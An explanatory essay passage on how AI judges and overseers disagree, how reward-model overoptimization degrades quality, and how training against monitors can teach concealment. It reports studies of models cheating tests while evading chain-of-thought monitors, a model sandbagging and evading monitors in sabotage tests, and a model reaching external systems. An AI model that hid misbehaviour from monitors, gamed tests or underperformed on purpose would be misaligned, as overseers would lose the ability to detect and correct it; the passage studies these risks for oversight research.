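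One psychiatrist gave 332 of 360 chatbot responses a score of 2 on whether the chatbot made its limitations clear. She gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that a colleague scored 4. According to interviews, their scores differed because she wanted the chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while her colleague was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The average of their scores would describe a standard that neither of them holds, and hiring more psychiatrists would only measure that average more precisely.

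The correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement. If most responses deserve similar scores, small differences between raters account for much of the variation, and here the scores were typically about half a point from the average. But the psychiatrists differed most on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

Another study of mental health chatbots, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), had 27 clinicians rate worrying behaviour. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchanges had a correlation of 0.41, lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and an AI judge. The AI judge may have learned to rate roughly as the average clinician would, which is useful only if developers want that average as their standard.

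Agreement can be much higher on concrete questions. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts followed a set protocol to judge 198 outputs from AI agents that operate phones, including whether an agent's action was unsafe or merely wrong. Their kappa was probably between 0.69 and 0.85. Judging whether the engineering assistant left notes for a later project seems closer to this task than judging whether a whole plant is safe enough, which seems more like the questions that divided the psychiatrists.

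### Writing the standard down

The obvious remedy is to give every judge the same written standard. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses one in training. A model criticises a response using a principle drawn at random from a list, then revises the response. The developers train the model on the revisions, then have an AI judge choose which of two new responses better fits a randomly drawn principle, and they use its choices as the reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also uses a written specification in training.

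He and colleagues point out that these methods leave interpretation to the judging model. "Minimize harm" might cover only physical injury in one verdict and include damage to someone's reputation in the next. One simple improvement is to tell judges how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues borrowed 12 approaches from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its broad purpose, and gave all five judges the same one. This usually reduced disagreement, but each approach worked better for some rules than for others. Someone also has to choose the approach, and narrow and broad readings can produce opposite verdicts.

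They also had an AI rewrite five disputed rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, small changes in wording reduced average entropy from 0.41 to 0.03. Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change of meaning in the five selected rewrites. But in one pair of wordings, one requires a response to oppose torture, while the other only requires it not to condone torture. A response about gardening would fail the first and pass the second. They accept that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

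Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, took this much further. At Cisco AI Defense, they need consistent labels for filters that detect harmful conversations. Their standard for harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. When AI graders from different companies disagree, an AI traces the dispute to an unclear passage in the standard and drafts a ruling, which a person approves or changes.

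GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on whether a user intended harassment in about 24 of every 1,000 real conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in one of every 1,000 when given the full standard. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold. Part of the gain may come from the models flagging fewer conversations, since the standard excludes many borderline cases, such as abuse of fictional characters, and models that rarely flag anything will rarely disagree. Berlin and Swanda had as few as 16 conversations that counted as harassment, so it is hard to tell how well the models agree on those.

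Human graders benefited less from the detail. On non-violent crime, three people who read the full standard disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 test conversations, while three AI graders disagreed on only 84. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. This is a serious problem for an overseer who is supposed to be a person with AI help, because only the AI may be able to apply a standard detailed enough to produce agreement.

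### Precedents and panels

Courts also promote consistency by following earlier decisions. A developer could do the same by attaching worked examples to the standard, as Berlin and Swanda do. If the overseer has already rejected a chlorine tank beside a school, later judges know what to do with a tank beside a hospital. They still have to decide whether a tank beside a motorway is similar enough, and an early mistake will spread to every case that resembles it. Berlin and Swanda didn't test how much of their improvement came from the examples rather than the rules.

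Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy changed different verdicts for different judges, so a panel should cancel many of these random errors. But a panel can't reconcile judges who want different things, and its verdict then depends on who sits on it and how it counts their votes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, on the requests where OpenAI's five models diverged most, all five broke the rules 9.7% of the time by the graders' majority vote. The figure rose to 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough to fail a response.

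Letting any judge veto a project as catastrophic works when the judges differ only in strictness. In the chlorine dispute, however, giving both sides a veto would block every project that uses chlorine. Unanimous approval can also mislead if the judges share the same errors. Berlin and Swanda avoid voting and treat disagreement between models as a sign that the standard needs another ruling, which leaves the decision to a person.

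### A judge that never changes

Developers can try to prevent drift in an AI judge by keeping the same version of the model and setting its temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges set up this way ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the test. Ayyagari suspects that the cause is how cloud services process many requests together, but didn't confirm this.

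Most of this noise averaged out. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the same models in the top five every time. Changing the judge made more difference. On one test, Gemini and two versions of Claude Sonnet disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of the pairs of models. Even switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed about five of 45 pairs. Ayyagari studied preferences between answers, and safety verdicts may be more or less stable, but the results support keeping the same judge throughout training.

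Developers may not fully control whether a judge stays frozen. Ayyagari planned to test an older version of Gemini, but the cloud service withdrew it during the study. A developer who depends on a frozen judge therefore needs to keep a copy of it. Freezing also preserves the judge's blind spots, and a judge that was good enough for this year's engineering assistant may be too weak for next year's. Replacing the judge then changes the standard all at once.

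### Appeal to a slower judge

A legal system lets people appeal to a higher court, which can correct a judge's reading of the law and make other judges follow the correction. He et al. note that AI training has no comparable safeguard. In the engineering assistant's case, an appeal might go to a team with more time, better tools and access to experiments. The team's decision would be closer to what the idealised overseer would say, and could become a precedent for the faster judges.

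The two graders in the kappa example would send 40 of every 1,000 outputs to appeal. If each appeal took one hour, a million outputs would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. Appeals would also miss any catastrophe among the 930 outputs that both graders accepted, unless the team reviewed a random sample of those.

More time settles a dispute only if the judges disagree about facts or have overlooked something. Two engineers who disagree about whether a valve will hold can test it. The psychiatrists had different ideas of what a chatbot owes a person in distress, and a higher judge would have to choose between those ideas. Berlin and Swanda saw the same limit in a sample of the disputes that remained under their long standard. In most of them, each AI grader cited a real provision but a different one, and a person could decide only by already having a view of how suspicious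 to be of the user.

### How a standard turns into a formula

He and colleagues describe a trade-off that lawmakers face. Clear, rigid rules are hard to adapt, while broader standards can cope with an uncertain future but are harder to apply consistently. Which is better depends largely on whether there are institutions to correct misreadings. AI developers have few of these, so they have good reason to choose precision, but each step towards precision gives up some of the adaptability that made a judge attractive.

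The engineering assistant's owners might begin with the instruction to reject any plant that "could cause large-scale harm". Their graders disagree about a pesticide factory, so the owners add that harm is large-scale if an accident could kill more than ten people. After a dispute about slow poisoning, they add a clause on exposure over 20 years, and after other disputes they add hundreds more. Eventually the graders agree on almost everything. Then the assistant proposes the two plants whose products are lethal only when mixed. Each plant satisfies every clause, so graders who follow the text all approve both.

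Berlin and Swanda count it as an error when human graders flag a death threat with no identifiable target, because their standard excludes such threats. That makes sense for a company that wants its filters to follow its policy. When the aim is to prevent catastrophes, a grader who departs from the text may be the only one who notices that the two plants share a drain. The owners could add a clause telling graders to reject anything else that could cause large-scale harm, but the graders would probably disagree about that clause as much as they did about the original instruction.

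## What happens to the verdicts when a model is trained against them

Even if every grader agreed on every verdict, training could still make the verdicts wrong. Researchers measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs, but training favours outputs that the judge scores highly. Suppose the engineering assistant drafts 1,000 designs for a plant and submits the one with the highest score. Each score is the design's true quality plus some error by the judge, so the winner probably came first partly because the judge overrated it. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average design is error, so a winner that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points above.

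In that simple case, a higher score still means a better design on average, so more selection helps. But quality can fall when the judge relies on a clue that stops predicting quality at the extremes. For example, a judge might have learned that safer plants come with longer safety reports, and the assistant might then learn to write a 2,000-page report for a mediocre plant.

### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

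Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human verdicts are expensive, so they used a large model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts, then optimised a GPT-3 language model against these imitation judges in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the imitation judge picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

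Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. True quality *R*, relative to the starting model, closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the judge. The α term gives the benefit of optimisation, and the β term gives the loss that eventually exceeds it. For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

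With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, quality stops rising where α − 2β*d* = 0, which gives *d* = 2 and *R* = 1. That distance corresponds to about 147 drafts.

| Drafts to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The judge's score for the winning draft rises throughout the table, so developers who looked only at that score would not know that quality had peaked. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is a distance of about 2.7, and quality falls back to zero at about 7.4.

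Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β, so the model could move further before quality fell. A larger language model didn't reach the peak noticeably sooner, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

The same pattern appears in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences without building a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, so removing the judge as a separate model doesn't remove the problem.

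Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the judge. If *K* is the divergence and *M* the number of comparisons the judge learned from, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Developers can train harder against a judge if they collect more verdicts, but this limit rises very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log *M*, and raises the upper bound on the gain by only about 40%.

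*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that, on problems with checkable answers, best-of-*n* can keep improving instead of declining if most of the very highest-scoring answers are correct. Otherwise, developers need a rule for when to stop sampling.

These curves describe average quality, and one lethal plant in a million would hardly change the average. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

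### Why correcting a deceptive model may teach it to hide

Hubinger's argument for acting early begins with a model that already deceives its overseer, but badly. The overseer notices and gives the model a low score. The next training step changes the model's weights in whatever direction raises the score fastest. Either stopping the deception or getting better at it would raise the score. Since the model is already trying to deceive, a small change may be enough to make it succeed. The overseer then approves, and the developers see the same result as if training had removed the deception.

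An assistant trained to avoid being flagged for deception can either deceive less or hide its deception better. Let *s* be the share of projects on which it deceives, and *v* the chance that the overseer notices when it does, so that the overseer flags a share *s* × *v* of the projects. A small cut in *s* lowers that share in proportion to *v*, and a small cut in *v* lowers it in proportion to *s*. If the assistant deceives on 10% of projects and the overseer notices 90% of those deceptions, the pressure towards honesty is nine times the pressure towards concealment. If it deceives on 90% of projects and the overseer notices 10% of those deceptions, the pressure towards concealment is nine times the pressure towards honesty.

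So correction may work on a model that deceives rarely and clumsily. But this calculation assumes that training can change *s* and *v* equally easily. It may be much easier to teach a model to leave out one revealing sentence than to remove the aim behind it. If so, training could make even clumsy deception skilful.

Hubinger's buffer is meant to avoid this. The overseer checks a warning property before deception arises, such as whether the assistant considers only the current project. An assistant that only leaves notes for later projects has no reason to hide them, so a penalty is more likely to stop it from leaving them.

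One reader objected that training on the overseer's verdict would produce a model that only *appears* to have the warning property, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that before deception arises, developers face only overfitting, in which training exploits accidental flaws in the signal without any model trying to fool anyone. He expected that problem to be solvable. Gao and colleagues' curves show that it can still be serious, since quality fell even though their models presumably weren't trying to fool anyone either. Even if the buffer means that no model is deliberately working against them, developers still have to stop training before quality peaks.

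Another critic thought Hubinger was too pessimistic about catching deception after it appears. He argued that an overseer trained to detect deception in a model would become very good at it, unless the model was much smarter than the overseer. He compared this to a method in which one network produces fakes while another learns to spot them. The comparison also supports Hubinger's pessimism, because engineers use that method to produce convincing fakes.

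Christiano gave a related warning in 2018 about tools for looking inside a model. Developers who find a fault this way can train it out and look again, but after many rounds they may have removed the faults that people can understand and left the rest. He would use the tools this way only if he had great confidence in them. If developers had any doubts about the tools and found one potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

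### Penalising the reasoning that a monitor reads

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI, can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalise a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning.

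Baker and other researchers at OpenAI studied that penalty in 2025, and their work is the usual source for the warning that a model trained with it may stop revealing its misbehaviour in its reasoning but go on misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, adds that the pressure to hide misbehaviour can be indirect. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks, they may, over several training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

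*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained against a monitor can learn to cheat often and rarely be caught. The researchers trained a small model to write programs that passed the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning, then selected a version that often cheated without revealing it. They identified cheating with extra tests hidden from the model. The model cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. In 1,000 tasks, that would be about 863 cheats, of which the monitor would flag about 12, so the model would look almost honest to anyone relying on the monitor. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the result shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

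They then tried to reverse the damage without using a monitor's verdicts. For each task, the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and answer. An attempt gets a higher reward if its answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts, so reasoning that would fit any answer gets little reward. A penalty also limits changes in which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

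After this training, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4% but still less than half. The number of undetected cheats per 1,000 tasks fell from about 851 to about 167. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, which would have reduced the number to about 262 even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4%. The monitor raised false alarms on only 3.9% of the honest programs.

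*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses the same approach to argue that training against a monitor need not make reasoning unreadable. Its theoretical argument assumes that training never removes information about the output from the reasoning, only adds it. This assumption might fail for a model that has a reason to leave something out.

### Accidents and a less readable model

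AI companies have also exposed reasoning to automated graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines such a case at OpenAI, which found the mistake after building a system to detect it in its training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's measure of how well monitors could read the reasoning stayed fairly constant, and OpenAI concluded that the grading probably hadn't done substantial damage.

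The reviewer mostly agreed, but described how the measurement could have missed some harm. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, or about 15 in every million episodes in the whole run, and the grader lowered the score each time. The model might learn never to mention the desire, while the rest of its reasoning, and so the overall measure, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed something of this kind at around 3%. Even a tiny fraction of a large company's training run may exceed the training in most published experiments, so those experiments offer limited reassurance.

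At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also lists earlier incidents, including another error that affected Opus 4.6. Both companies treated the exposure as a mistake, but the effectiveness of a rule against training on reasoning depends on the checks that enforce it.

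Reasoning may also become harder to monitor because training on final answers can spill over into it, or because a new model can pick up habits from an older model's outputs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text.

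OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But the flag rate is *s* × *v*, so it would also halve if Astra behaved just as badly and the monitors detected it half as often. OpenAI's other evidence for the improvement includes tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope, and those tests are stronger evidence here than the number of flags.

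Nobody has shown that pressure from a monitor caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were concerned about Astra's looped design, which lets a network run the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several of them worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

### A judge that training never sees

One remedy is to keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the results. Anwar and colleagues knew about the 851 undetected cheats only because they had held some tests back. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends several such checks, including a frozen judge from an independent family of models and periodic audits by experts. All of them have to stay outside the training loop because they are meant to reveal when the training judge's scores no longer reflect real performance.

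The second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors, such as the textbook's mistake about the two by-products. Gao and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own experiment, because different judge models may share many errors.

A held-out judge also loses its independence with use. If the developers adjust the training after each unfavorable verdict and stop at a favorable one, they have trained against the judge by hand. A few uses do little damage. Choosing the best of ten finished models moves a distance of only 1.18 by the best-of-*n* formula, well short of the peak in the example. Choosing among a million versions would move much farther, and an automated search for better training methods could compare that many without anyone deciding to train on the held-out judge.

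### Stopping a run instead of correcting it

Developers can also choose not to use certain verdicts as rewards. If the overseer finds signs of deception, the developers stop the run, discard the model and start again. That way, no training step rewards the model for hiding what the overseer saw.

Suppose 20% of training runs produce a malign assistant, and the overseer catches three quarters of those. Out of 100 runs, the overseer rejects 15 and approves 85, of which 5 are malign. If the developers restart after every rejection, the assistant the overseer finally approves has a 5.9% chance of being malign (5/85).

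Instead of restarting, developers could train each rejected assistant until the overseer approves it. That is safer than restarting only if the extra training leaves fewer than 5.9% of those assistants still malign but better at hiding it. Nobody can currently measure that fraction, because the overseer can't detect the ones that hide successfully. Restarting is therefore the more cautious choice, though an expensive one for a company that has spent months on a training run.

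Restarting doesn't help much if the whole method is bad. Suppose 90% of runs would produce a malign assistant. With the same overseer, all 10 good assistants and about 22 of the 90 malign ones would pass out of every 100, so the assistant the developers accept would be malign about 69% of the time. They would need about three attempts on average to get there, and might conclude that retrying had worked. This is why Christiano advised reworking the project, which means finding out why training produced the fault, rather than simply running it again.

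OpenAI's safety overview describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model of Astra's class before anyone inside the company uses it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause followed a test in which an unreleased model reached external systems. It shows that a company will sometimes stop a very large run, but OpenAI was responding to an event that had already happened. A judge's suspicion about a model's motives would be much easier to argue away.

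### Improving the judge as the model improves

Christiano's plan for amplification keeps the overseer ahead of the model by strengthening both together. Gao and colleagues estimated what a regular replacement of the judge might achieve. If developers divide the distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new judge for each, true quality rises by

β*d* log *k*.

In the reinforcement learning example, quality had fallen back to zero at a distance of 7.4. With four judges used in succession, quality at that distance would be about 5.1, far above the single-judge peak of 1.4. The calculation assumes that each new judge is as good on the changed model's outputs as the first was on the original's, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption. New judges also don't reduce the ordinary noise that makes the best-scoring design look better than it is.

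Developers can make a judge worse by updating it on the latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a task with two requirements and a judge that checks only one of them. Suppose a plant must not leak and must also produce enough fertiliser, and the judge checks for leaks. The developers test the judge by asking how often it scores a successful design above a failed one, with ties counting as half. If *q* is the share of failed designs that don't leak, a perfect leak judge scores

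1 − *q*/2.

Early in training, most failed designs leak. If *q* is 0.2, the perfect judge scores 0.9. Later, the assistant has learned to prevent leaks, and its designs fail mainly because they produce too little fertiliser. If *q* is then 0.96, the same perfect judge scores 0.52, barely better than chance. The developers may conclude that the judge has deteriorated and retrain it on fresh designs, labelled only as successes or failures. Almost none of those designs leak, so the judge mostly learns to predict fertiliser output.

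Cieślak and Łubiński observed each part of this in experiments. In one setting, a perfect checker's score fell from 0.833 to 0.515 as the model improved. In another, which used short texts with labelled emotions, the test ranked a judge that was worse at its own task higher, because that judge also picked up information about the other requirement. On a benchmark of heart recordings, retraining a judge in response to the misleading score made it worse on outputs from other models, and it let more violations through. They don't claim that any AI company follows this exact procedure, but companies do use its components.

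The proposed remedy is to test the judge on the failures it is supposed to catch, and to keep old failures in its training data after the model has stopped producing them. For the engineering assistant, that means keeping an archive of the leaking plants it has proposed. The archive would help a new judge retain the ability to recognise leaks, but it could only contain faults that an earlier overseer had noticed.
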